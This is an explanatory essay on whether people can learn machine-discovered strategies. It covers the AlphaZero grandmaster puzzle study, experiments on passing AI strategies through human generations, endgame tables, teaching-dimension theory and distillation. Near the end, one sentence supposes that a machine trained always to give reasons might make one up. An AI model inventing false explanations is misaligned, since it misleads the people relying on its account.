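The filter may accept an idea as new even if grandmasters already know it from analysis, because an idea they rarely get to play will leave little trace in their games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective. They point out that describing a concept in words makes it resemble existing ones, and that a familiar idea can still be new in the kind of position where AlphaZero uses it.

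### What the grandmasters did

The four grandmasters who took part have all held a world championship title. The preprint by Schut and colleagues names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published version does not name them.

In the first phase, each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred line and some of its calculations. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned to new positions. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase at random. They gave the players no explanation in words and never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

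Each player was given 36 to 48 puzzles, but the second phase repeated the puzzles from the first, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. An answer had to match AlphaZero's move to count as correct, and according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
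| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The published version gives the fourth player's last score as 7 out of 15, but the 15 is probably a misprint for 16. A score of 7 out of 15 would be 47%, a gain of nine percentage points, while the same table reports a gain of six. A gain of six fits 7 out of 16, or 44%, which is the percentage in the preprint. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

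### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one of the first-phase puzzles, White wants to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square from which it helps to control the centre, but AlphaZero moves it to g5. If Black then pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase it away, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so White has lost no time, and the only difference from the position the grandmaster wanted is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

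The difference matters a few moves later, when Black has put the king behind that pawn. After some exchanges, White can let Black capture the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, this trade leaves White better off because Black's king is vulnerable, even though players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six together. The same trade loses the game for White if the pawn is still on h7.

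The queen sacrifice described at the start led immediately to checkmate, so anyone could confirm that it worked. In this puzzle, White keeps bringing out pieces while a queen down, and the advantage takes a long time to appear. The solution is therefore hard to find and hard to check, although the reason for the first bishop move can be explained in a few sentences.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later gives up a pawn next to its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this idea as well, but afterwards explained that the queen on d2 stops a black knight from advancing, protects a pawn and supports the later pawn sacrifice, which the grandmaster called "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

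It is less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit a large part of good chess. They concede that the exact link between the examples is not obvious and try to clarify it with a graph that connects AlphaZero's concepts to familiar ones. The graph links this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which does little to narrow it down.

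The grandmaster could therefore give reasons for individual moves and did better in new positions, but nobody could say precisely what the concept was. If the improvement is real, the grandmaster gained a skill and a partial understanding of some examples. The grandmaster would find it hard to teach others the concept without being able to state it.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average matches the table, which shows a net gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts. The standard error, which measures how much the average might vary by chance, seems too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 give a standard error of at least 0.32.

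With the larger error, the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figure. That would normally still count as significant, but the calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent even though only four people took part. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence of a gain. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

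The first grandmaster accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues say that the sample is small and that the result should "only be seen as a proof of concept". Their abstract is less careful and presents the study as showing that such teaching is possible at the highest human level.

A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The researchers compared the network students with others trained on random positions, but every grandmaster received the lesson being tested. AlphaZero's solutions often begin with a strange, quiet move. After seeing a dozen of them, a player may start to look for such moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for ideas that are not obvious. That is probably true,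 but knowing that the answer is likely to look odd is still a useful hint, and grandmasters don't get it in an ordinary game. Testing each player on concepts left out of the lesson would have shown how much the hint helped.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the preprint, raises another doubt. Strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they overlook one critical move further on. Provoking a pawn to h6 is a standard idea, so a grandmaster may well have considered the bishop move and failed to see that the queen sacrifice would work eight half-moves later. In that case, the player already knew the concept but did not calculate far enough. The puzzles cannot fully separate missing concepts from missed calculations. However, the lesson can hardly have made grandmasters better at calculation in general, so weaker calculation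 may explain why they missed the first puzzles but does not easily explain why they later improved.

The scoring also counts only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player might choose a move that is almost as good, for sound reasons, and get no credit. Learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose might raise a player's score without noticeably improving their play. A second measure, such as how much each chosen move reduced the player's winning chances, would have helped, as it did in the Go studies.

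The results also come from very favourable conditions. The participants rank in the top 0.004% of rated players, and Kramnik had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero. The concepts had already passed a filter for teachability. Even so, players did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. Because each concept was taught to only one player, nobody can tell whether these five were too difficult, four examples were too few, or the second set of puzzles happened to be harder.

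### Where people and AlphaZero differ

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero finds plans that grandmasters miss partly because people learn which ideas belong in which positions. A player who sees an exposed king thinks of attacking it, and one who sees an attacked queen thinks of saving it. These habits save time and are usually right, but they make players overlook exceptions. AlphaZero also gives less weight to the value of the pieces than grandmasters do, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

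Both differences appear in the puzzles. To find the bishop manoeuvre, a player must be willing to give up a queen for less than its usual value. To find the queen retreat to c1, a player must be willing to switch play to the other side of the board while an attack on the king still looks promising. Players already know the ideas behind both plans and are surprised that they apply in these positions. This may be why grandmasters could learn from so few examples.

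The second reason is that AlphaZero was trained to find the best move, whereas a human player is trying to beat a particular opponent who gets tired and runs short of time. A risky plan that needs ten accurate moves may be best for AlphaZero but unwise for a human, so a grandmaster who understands the plan might still be right not to play it.

### Later work on machine concepts in chess

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the concept-vector method to a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, and did not try to teach anyone. Their methods recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but usually with only 50% to 65% accuracy by the fifteenth of the network's 18 layers.

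The team also tried Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy fell again, dropping from about 84% to 72% for knights on well-protected advanced squares. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers drift towards "alien" representations.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. A concept may become hard to read because the last layers are turning an evaluation into a move, even if they contain no unfamiliar chess knowledge. McGrath and colleagues found that most human concepts stayed readable through AlphaZero's later layers once the network had computed them, so the fading may be particular to some networks. Still, it suggests that a method that looks only for human concepts could miss much of what a strong network does just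 before it moves.

Another team could repeat the human part of the grandmaster study without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used. They could not share AlphaZero's code or the players' individual answers. A new trial could give the same puzzles to more players and include a comparison group.

Schut and colleagues also propose letting players try their own moves during the lesson and see how AlphaZero replies. In their study, a grandmaster who preferred to move the bishop to e3 immediately saw why AlphaZero's line worked but could not ask what was wrong with the bishop move. Open Go programs already let professionals test their own moves this way.

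## What makes a machine's strategy learnable for people?

The grandmaster study had four participants and no comparison group, so it provided little evidence about why people learn some machine strategies and not others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 1,155 participants in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They designed a puzzle that people almost always play badly, trained a small program to play it well, and tracked the program's strategy as successive groups of people learned it.

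### A puzzle in which early losses pay

Each puzzle is a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. A player makes ten moves along the links, and each link gives a reward of −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. The links out of a node appear only when the player reaches it, so nobody can plan the whole route in advance.

Every point also has a level from 0 to 3, which the player cannot see. Links between points on level 0 can be worth 200, so a player who always takes the largest gain can stay there and collect up to 2,000. Links worth 400 start only from level 3, and every route from level 0 to level 3 includes at least three losses of 50. A player who takes three of these losses first can then make seven moves worth 400 each and finish with 2,650.

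The program learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how many points each available move will eventually bring. Training moves the estimate for a move closer to

*r* + 0.99 × (the highest estimate among the moves available next),

where *r* is the reward for the move itself. Once the network has learned that the 400-point links are valuable, this formula raises its estimate for the loss that leads to them, then for the loss before that one. In the best case, a loss on the first move leads to 2,650 points, while taking 200 points first and the losses afterwards leads to 2,450. The program played 20,000 practice games on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. It settled on the cautious strategy at first and found the better one later.

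Only one of the 600 people in the experiment's 15 human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it from that person. The strategy is simple, but participants avoided the routes that would have revealed it. Their odds of following a path with three losses were only about 30% of the odds for comparable random moves.

They also had little practice. The first players in each population tried six puzzles before the researchers recorded their play, compared with the program's 20,000 games. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore describe the strategy as beyond human reach only within the limits of the experiment. They found no clear evidence that more practice made people less averse to losses, but no participant practised for hours, as a keen player of a real game would.

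### What people passed on

Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained programs, and all players in later generations were human.

From the second generation on, each learner saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Learners knew that some might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four puzzles, the learner watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same puzzle alone. The learner then solved four new puzzles, which tested whether the learning transferred. The next generation learned from recordings of these solutions.

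In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used the program's strategy in every later generation. In the other 6, the strategy reached the generation after the machines but did not last. The mixed populations scored about 405 points more per puzzle than the human-only populations in the generation that learned directly from machines, and about 229 points more in the last generation.

The researchers classified each population by its best player, so the strategy counted as preserved even if only one person in eight used it. A strategy with so few users can easily be lost by chance. Suppose only one player in a generation uses it. Each of the eight learners in the next generation has a five-in-eight chance of being offered that player as a teacher. If three in ten of the learners who get the offer learn the strategy, all eight will miss it about 19% of the time. Brinkmann and colleagues point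 out that larger groups are less likely to lose the strategy because more people get a chance to learn it.

Participants also wrote descriptions of their approach, which later players did not see. Three annotators, who did not know which kind of population each description came from, marked whether it mentioned accepting losses on purpose. About 30% to 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed populations mentioned this. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, except in the one where a person had discovered the strategy and half of the last generation described it.

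So a good share of the learners had only seen a rule in moves but could put it into words themselves, as people did in Go. The true share may be higher, because participants knew that no later player would read what they wrote and so had little reason to be thorough.

It is less certain whether they understood the rule. Someone who understands why taking the losses first works also knows that it stops working when too few moves remain. With seven moves left, three losses and four gains of 400 bring 1,450 points, slightly more than the 1,400 from seven gains of 200. With six moves left, taking the losses brings only 1,050 points, compared with 1,200 from six gains of 200. A six-move puzzle would therefore have separated people who understood the strategy from those who had only learned to take losses first, but every puzzle in the experiment had ten moves.

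Comparing the two kinds of population shows the value of having someone who knows the strategy. It doesn't show that machines teach differently from people, because nearly all of the human-only populations had nobody to learn the strategy from. In the one human-only population where someone discovered it, the strategy spread from that person in much the same way.

### Three conditions and a simulation

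Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems if it meets three conditions:

- People rarely find it on their own.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- People can see that it works better than what they already do.

The researchers had adjusted the reward networks until they met all three. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or, when it required a long and exact sequence of moves, failed to learn it. The experiment shows that some strategies are hard to find but easy to learn, but it can't show how common they are among machines' discoveries. Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that the range may be fairly narrow. They place AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outside it because the program's success has not yet given people new intuitions.

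The third condition, being able to choose whom to learn from, is easy to overlook. Learners in this experiment could see the players' scores, and 86.7% chose the best player available. Choosing well also matters when no machine is involved. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning* (2022), 3,450 people passed methods for sorting an unknown sequence of numbers down through 12 generations. The complex methods survived when learners could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they often died out, and the populations gradually shifted to methods that were easier to pass on but worked less well.

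Brinkmann and colleagues also built a computer simulation in which they could vary how hard the better strategy was to find and to learn. It ran for 20 generations of 20 simulated people, with five simulated machines added at the start. Each simulated person made ten attempts to find a strategy and aimed at the better one in 1% of them. The machines made between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts and, in the unbiased version, aimed at the better strategy half the time.

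Suppose one in every thousand attempts aimed at the better strategy succeeds. Each person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one of the 400 people does is about 4%. That chance rises to about 39% for one unbiased machine with 1,000 attempts, and to about 92% for five such machines.

In the simulation, even after the strategy was found, it died out when learners often failed to pick it up or when noisy scores made it hard to tell who was worth learning from. The preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller simulation with five generations of eight. There, adding machines did not help the better strategy survive if learners chose their teachers at random.

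These results follow fairly directly from the assumptions. In particular, the simulated people in the published version always adopt the better strategy once they have learned it, which real people don't always do.

### How human bias wears a solution away

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people solved smaller networks with six points, eight moves and losses of up to 100. Players could see the whole network. Each player watched the previous player's attempt at the same network and then had 15 seconds to enter a route.

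The researchers used 800 networks and ran two chains of eight players on each. One chain was entirely human, and in the other the second player was an algorithm. Avoiding large losses led to worse results in half of the networks and better results in the other half. The algorithm was designed to do about as well as a person overall but with the opposite bias, so it would accept a large loss early in the route.

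In the networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the first person to play after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing. When an algorithm's solution and a person's solution scored the same, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's.

The players did not know who had produced the solution, so prejudice against machines cannot explain this. They also copied less from human solutions that contained large losses. Each player seems to have removed some of the moves that looked wrong, until the route was an ordinary human one again.

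Several differences might explain why the strategy persisted in the later experiment. It was the same for every puzzle, while a route from the earlier study was useful on only one network. It could raise a player's best possible score by nearly a third, while the earlier algorithm was only about as good as a person. Learners in the later experiment could also choose their teacher and see several demonstrations. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered most.

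Brinkmann and colleagues also modelled chains in which algorithms appeared at random throughout, rather than only once near the start, and found that the improvement lasted. Go players have this advantage, since they can consult the program again whenever their own habits return.

### Chess endings with perfect play and no reasons

In the reward networks, a person could understand why the strategy worked after a few demonstrations. Chess endgame tables are much harder to learn from. They list every possible position with a small number of pieces and give the result of best play from each.

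A computer builds the table backwards. It starts by marking every position that is already won, for example because Black is checkmated. It then marks the positions in which White can move to one of these, followed by the positions in which every black move leads to a position already marked. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions. It also records how long each win takes by counting the steps. A program can then play perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move and picking the best move.

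Ken Thompson, who co-created the chess machine Belle, built such a table for king and queen against king and rook. The four pieces have about 15 million possible arrangements on the board, and the side with the queen usually wins. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a tournament in New Jersey where top players called the win "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed to achieve it against the computer's defence.

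Michie (1985) describes a similar scene at a conference. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win with the queen, although every position they reached was winning. The program chose whichever move delayed defeat the longest, and its defence seemed bizarre to them. Michie gives the example of a rule every player learns for this ending, never to separate the king from the rook.

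The masters' knowledge had worked well enough against people. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* attributes the ending's apparent ease to defenders who usually don't know how to make it difficult. The masters had learned to beat ordinary defence, and their experience hadn't shown them how much they were missing.

The American grandmaster Walter Browne did learn to win this ending. Chess allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the player with the queen must capture the rook or give checkmate within fifty moves. In 1978, Browne played the side with the queen against Belle and conceded a draw after 45 moves. He prepared better for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50.

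In *Browne v Belle*, the player who writes as DavidMMIX points out that Browne kept using one idea, zugzwang, throughout the final 16 moves of that win. A player in zugzwang would be safe if they could pass, but any move makes their position worse. Other players can learn to create zugzwang and use it in positions that Browne never faced. But two games are little evidence of what he had learned, and the last-minute finish suggests that he was still some way from perfect play. Rubery mentions only that Browne had prepared better, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from studying the table rather than from ordinary analysis.

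A person can also study the examples in a table and work out ideas that others can learn. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn published three books that used Thompson's tables to analyse more than twenty endings of this kind. Rubery gives a position in which Black can hold out for 19 moves before checkmate, and reports that Nunn calls Black's set-up a "third-rank defence" with particular practical value. With a name for the set-up, a player can recognise a group of positions that the table only lists one by one.

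The table is reliable for verification because another computer can rebuild it and compare the entries. It is hard to learn from, though, because someone has to find the ideas first.

### The human window

Donald Michie's three grades of machine learning include a test of whether a machine's rules improve human performance. He used the term **human window** for the range of rules that are small enough for a person to remember and quick enough to carry out.

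Thompson's table takes almost no thought to use, because the player only has to look up the position, but nobody can memorise its millions of entries. Exhaustive search is easy to memorise, because its only rule is to try every move and every reply until the game is decided, but people are too slow to carry it out. If White has 20 moves in each position and Black has 10 replies, looking just three moves ahead for each side means going through 8 million lines of play.

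The strategy from the reward networks is well within what people can learn. It can be stated in one sentence and applied in a few seconds, even though the program needed thousands of games to find it. So the time a machine takes to discover a strategy is a poor guide to how hard it will be for people to learn.

Many machine-learned rules are somewhere in between. One common form is the decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. A tree in which every case takes ten yes-or-no questions is quick to use, but it can contain 1,023 different questions, so a person would need it written down.

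Michie (1982) discusses patterns in the rook-against-knight ending that chess masters recognise easily but that were effectively impossible to program by hand. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 built decision trees for these patterns from examples. A master and a decision tree may give the same answers, although the master could not have written the tree and might not recognise it as their own knowledge.

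The window varies from person to person. A player who knows what zugzwang is can remember Browne's method as "keep putting Black in zugzwang", while a beginner would have to learn a much longer description. Paper and extra time also widen the window, which helps an engineer more than a chess player in a timed game.

### When a correct explanation does harm

Muggleton and colleagues, who define comprehensibility by a transfer test, also compared learning from examples with learning from a machine's rule. Their participants could not work out a certain relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after reading the rule a program had learned. When the program had invented a term for part of a rule, people's performance also depended partly on whether the term had a meaningful name.

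Ai and colleagues taught people machine-learned rules for simple two-player games. The rules sometimes helped, but sometimes people who learned them did worse than people who taught themselves. The harmful rules were true, but people probably did worse because the effort of following them left less for looking at the game.

The researchers propose a "cognitive window" with two limits, which closely resemble Michie's. First, the explanation should not require people to search through too many possible rules to find the right one. Second, applying the rule should take less mental work than solving the problem without it. This makes Michie's idea easier to test, because researchers can estimate both quantities before they teach anyone.

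Teachers can sometimes get around the first limit by changing the order of the lessons. In a later experiment, Ai and colleagues taught beginners merge sort, a method that puts a list in order by combining shorter lists that are already sorted. People understood it better when they learned the simpler part before the more complex one, and some rediscovered the general strategy of splitting a problem into smaller problems. But teaching a machine's strategy this way requires knowing which simpler ideas it is made of. People already knew this for merge sort, but for queen against rook, players had to work it out from the table.

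## Where does teaching fail as the gap in ability grows?

Each machine in these experiments was better than people at a single game or puzzle, and the people who studied it still missed much of what it could do. With a wider gap, teaching could fail even if the teacher is honest, patient and always right. More examples will fix only some of the possible failures, so it helps to consider them separately.

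### The learner may need too many examples

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's examples alone. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) worked out the fewest examples such a lesson needs. In their theory, a concept is a rule that answers yes or no for every case. The learner starts with a list of concepts that might be right and crosses off each one that gives the wrong answer for an example. The lesson ends when only the concept being taught remains.

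The **teaching dimension** is the smallest number of labelled examples that singles out one concept among all those the learner considers possible. For a whole list *C*, Goldman and Kearns take the concept that needs the most:

TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (the size of the smallest set of examples that fits *c* and nothing else in *C*)

The examples have to work for every learner who crosses off concepts in this way, so the teacher and learner can't use a private code, such as agreeing that the seventh case stands for the seventh concept.

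Suppose a learner knows that a fairground ride has a minimum age in whole years. Two examples, "17, no" and "18, yes", show that the minimum is 18, however many ages were possible. On a continuous scale, no finite number of examples can identify a threshold exactly, as *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out, but two can narrow it to as small a range as the teacher likes. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of finding a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 questions if each one halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples.

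Now suppose that at most one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A teacher can teach that compound 412 does by showing that one success, but teaching that none of them does takes all 1,000 failures, because each failure rules out only one compound. No list of 1,001 concepts can require more examples than this, since one example is always enough to rule out each of the 1,000 wrong concepts. The teaching dimension measures how many examples a teacher needs, so it can be huge even for an idea as simple as "none of them works," which the teacher could just say.

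The number of examples needed also depends on what else the learner thinks possible. If the learner knows that one of the compounds works, the teaching dimension falls from 1,000 to one. Goldman and Kearns prove that every list of concepts with the maximum teaching dimension contains one whose removal lowers the dimension to one.

Trust can shorten the lesson too. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) observes that a learner who sees one failed compound might reason that a helpful teacher would have shown a success if there were one. One example is then enough to teach that no compound works. The paper gives a similar argument for rules that require certain switches to be on or off. If a lamp lights for off-on-off-off and for off-on-on-on, a learner who trusts the teacher will guess that only the first two switches matter. Two examples are enough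 for any number of switches, while the ordinary teaching dimension doubles with each added switch and passes a million at 20. Go players could not reason like this from AlphaGo's published games, because nobody had chosen those games to teach a particular idea.

A more capable teacher doesn't always find a shorter lesson. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that the teaching dimension grows exponentially even for fairly small formulas built only from "and" and "or". For another natural class of concepts, finding the best set of examples is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

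### The teacher may misjudge the learner

Real learners sometimes make mistakes when ruling out concepts. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) gives the example of teaching "numbers ending in 7" by showing 27. This should rule out "prime numbers", but a learner may mistake 27 for a prime, say one time in ten. If the teacher also shows 77, and the learner is equally likely to mistake it for a prime, independently of the first mistake, the learner will fail to rule out "prime numbers" only one time in a hundred.

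Learners can also differ in how strongly they respond to an example. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line but leans towards zero. To teach it a slope of 1, the teacher has to show it a point from a line with a slope of 2. If the learner leans towards zero more than the teacher expects, it will settle on a lower slope, such as two-thirds. The learner may also see different features in an example than the teacher does. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) models this by transforming every example before the learner receives it.

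A wider gap in ability does not necessarily make this problem worse. A system that had studied many human learners might predict their mistakes better than a human teacher could. AlphaZero had no such information, since it trained without human games.

### The learner may not have the idea at all

A gardener believes a plant grows at any temperature above some minimum and wants to know that minimum. In fact, the plant grows only between 15 and 25 degrees. The teacher shows that it grows at 20 degrees but not at 30. No rule of the form "above some temperature" fits both examples, so the gardener has to reject every rule under consideration. More examples can't help, because they can only eliminate rules, not add new ones. A less strict gardener might dismiss the result at 30 degrees as bad luck and settle on a minimum of 15, believing the lesson had worked.

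Enlarging the list solves the problem. Once the gardener considers that there might also be a maximum temperature, four examples are enough to teach the exact rule in whole degrees: no growth at 14, growth at 15 and 25, and no growth at 26.

*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a learner as a set of starting concepts and a set of rules for which concepts open up others. For example, a child who can count can learn addition, addition opens up rectangular arrays of objects, and addition and arrays together open up multiplication. A child who lacks a lesson's prerequisites learns nothing from it. Taşkesen calls everything the child could eventually reach the "understanding horizon" and proves that no sequence of lessons leads beyond it.

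Even within the horizon, a little teaching may achieve nothing. Multiplication is three steps away from counting, so two lessons leave the child unable to multiply, however good they are. A teacher with six lessons to share among three such children can teach two of them to multiply by giving them three lessons each, but none if every child gets two. In Taşkesen's example, a second child has to learn about arrays before addition, so no single first lesson works for both that child and the first.

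Taşkesen defines the horizon as fixed, so a learner who later grasps a concept from beyond it counts as having developed a new mind, which the theory of teaching doesn't cover. The proof therefore doesn't show where the human horizon lies, or whether any particular machine discovery is beyond it. It does show why a failed lesson is hard to interpret. The gardener looked unteachable until someone mentioned a maximum temperature, and grandmasters who fail to learn an idea from four puzzles might likewise be missing only one step.

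### There may be no short explanation

A verbal explanation can replace many examples, but only if the discovery has a description short enough to say. Most possible rules have no such description, because there are far more possible rules than short descriptions.

Suppose a system answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so a full table of its answers takes 1,024 bits, one per answer, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Each description can pick out only one table, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that short, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵³ has a description half as long as the table. A better language wouldn't help, because the number of possible descriptions of a given length is the same in any language.

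*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses this argument to suggest that an AI's decisions may resist explanation. But the tables that resist compression are essentially random, unlike useful discoveries. AlphaZero plays well in positions that never came up in its training, which would be impossible if good moves followed no pattern.

A trained network is also a finite description of its own behaviour, much shorter than a full table of that behaviour. A network with 50 million weights of 32 bits each fits into 200 megabytes, while a table of the best move in every chess position would be too large for anyone to build. But people can't read the network's description, and 50 million numbers are far outside Michie's human window.

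In each case, there may be a still shorter description that people could use. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, since no general method can establish the shortest description of something. It may be common for a short principle to cover most of a discovery and a long list of exceptions to cover the rest. In the queen against rook ending, for example, "keep putting Black in zugzwang" is easy to remember but doesn't replace the table. A person can learn the principle and accept some loss of accuracy.

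### The teacher may be too strong for the student

Engineers often train a small network to imitate a large one, because the small one is cheaper to run. This is called **distillation**. In a language model, the teacher network gives a probability for every word that might come next in a text. The student network then adjusts its weights to reduce

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. The probabilities contain more information than a single correct word would, because they also show which other words were nearly right.

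Early studies found that the best teacher does not always produce the best student, a problem researchers called the **capacity gap**. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that Cho and Hariharan reduced the problem in 2019 by stopping the teacher's training early. A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues passed knowledge from teacher to student through networks of intermediate size. Researchers often described the gap in terms of size. For example, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) put the best teacher at about two and a half times the size of the student.

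Busbridge and colleagues give a more general account, based on networks with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They found that a teacher's size and amount of training affect the student only through the teacher's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Their formula has this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + the cost of imperfect imitation

A better teacher has a lower loss, but its predictions are harder to imitate, which adds to the student's loss. Past a certain point, this added loss grows faster than the teacher's loss falls. As a made-up example, if three teachers had losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2, and imperfect imitation added 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, their students would have losses of 3.2, 2.9 and 3.0, so the middle teacher would be best. The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached by training on ordinary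 text. The gap that matters is therefore in learning ability, which depends only partly on size, and a more capable student can benefit from a stronger teacher.

In these experiments, students learned only by imitating probabilities. A human pupil is more likely to get worked solutions, and networks can learn from those too. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments in which students learned mathematics from a teacher's written reasoning. They also compared the students' performance before and after training, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases, training had made the student worse, so the earlier studies had mostly been comparing how much harm different teachers did.

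Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks with plenty of room for the students to improve. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, they saw signs of the capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where teaching reliably helped. When they compared a teacher that wrote long solutions with one that wrote short ones, they saw it in only 2 of 10. If one teacher was far better than the other at the task, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. The quality of its reasoning mattered less. Most of the results come from single training runs and small tests, so the counts are rough.

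Another approach is to adapt the teacher to what the student can imitate, as Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *TeacherGRPO*. The simplest way of doing this destroyed the teacher's own ability to reason, but they report that their method avoids this and produces better students than the methods they compared it with.

These distillation experiments are only limited evidence about people. A student network has to imitate everything, including details it has no capacity to represent, whereas a person can ignore what they don't follow, ask a question or take away only the main idea. People also learn from a handful of examples, while Busbridge and colleagues trained students on billions of words. And a student network can reach a lower loss without anything that resembles understanding. The experiments do show that a more skilled teacher can be less useful to a given student, even when it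 isn't hiding anything, but not how strong a machine would have to be before people learned less from it than from a weaker one. Finding that out would require comparing how much people learn from different teachers, with a control group that receives no lessons.

### The knowledge may be tacit

Some knowledge is hard to pass on because the teacher can't state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this **tacit knowledge**. As Yampolskiy notes, most people can't explain how they recognise a face, although they do it many times a day.

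AlphaGo's value network had a similar limitation. Its ratings were judgements learned in training, and the program had no list of reasons it could print. Asking such a program about more moves only produces more ratings.

Tacit knowledge may still have a short explanation that its holder doesn't know. Quinlan's program, for example, found explicit rules for endgame patterns that chess masters could only recognise. People may also be able to learn the skill without the explanation. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who can't state a rule can still pick good examples of it. A geologist can choose rock samples that help students learn to tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones. The students mainly gain skill, and they may be no better at explaining it than the geologist was.

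A machine trained always to give a reason might make one up, which could be worse than giving none. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected made up explanations for their actions after the fact.

### Must an explanation be either incomplete or incomprehensible?

Yampolskiy combines several of these difficulties into a dilemma about superintelligent systems that act without restrictions. It doesn't apply to simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. He first argues that for some of a superintelligent system's decisions, no explanation could be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. He then concludes more broadly that no non-trivial explanation can be both.

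Yampolskiy's argument starts from the premise that a decision depends on all of its inputs. He imagines a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and weight is useless to a person, while one that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

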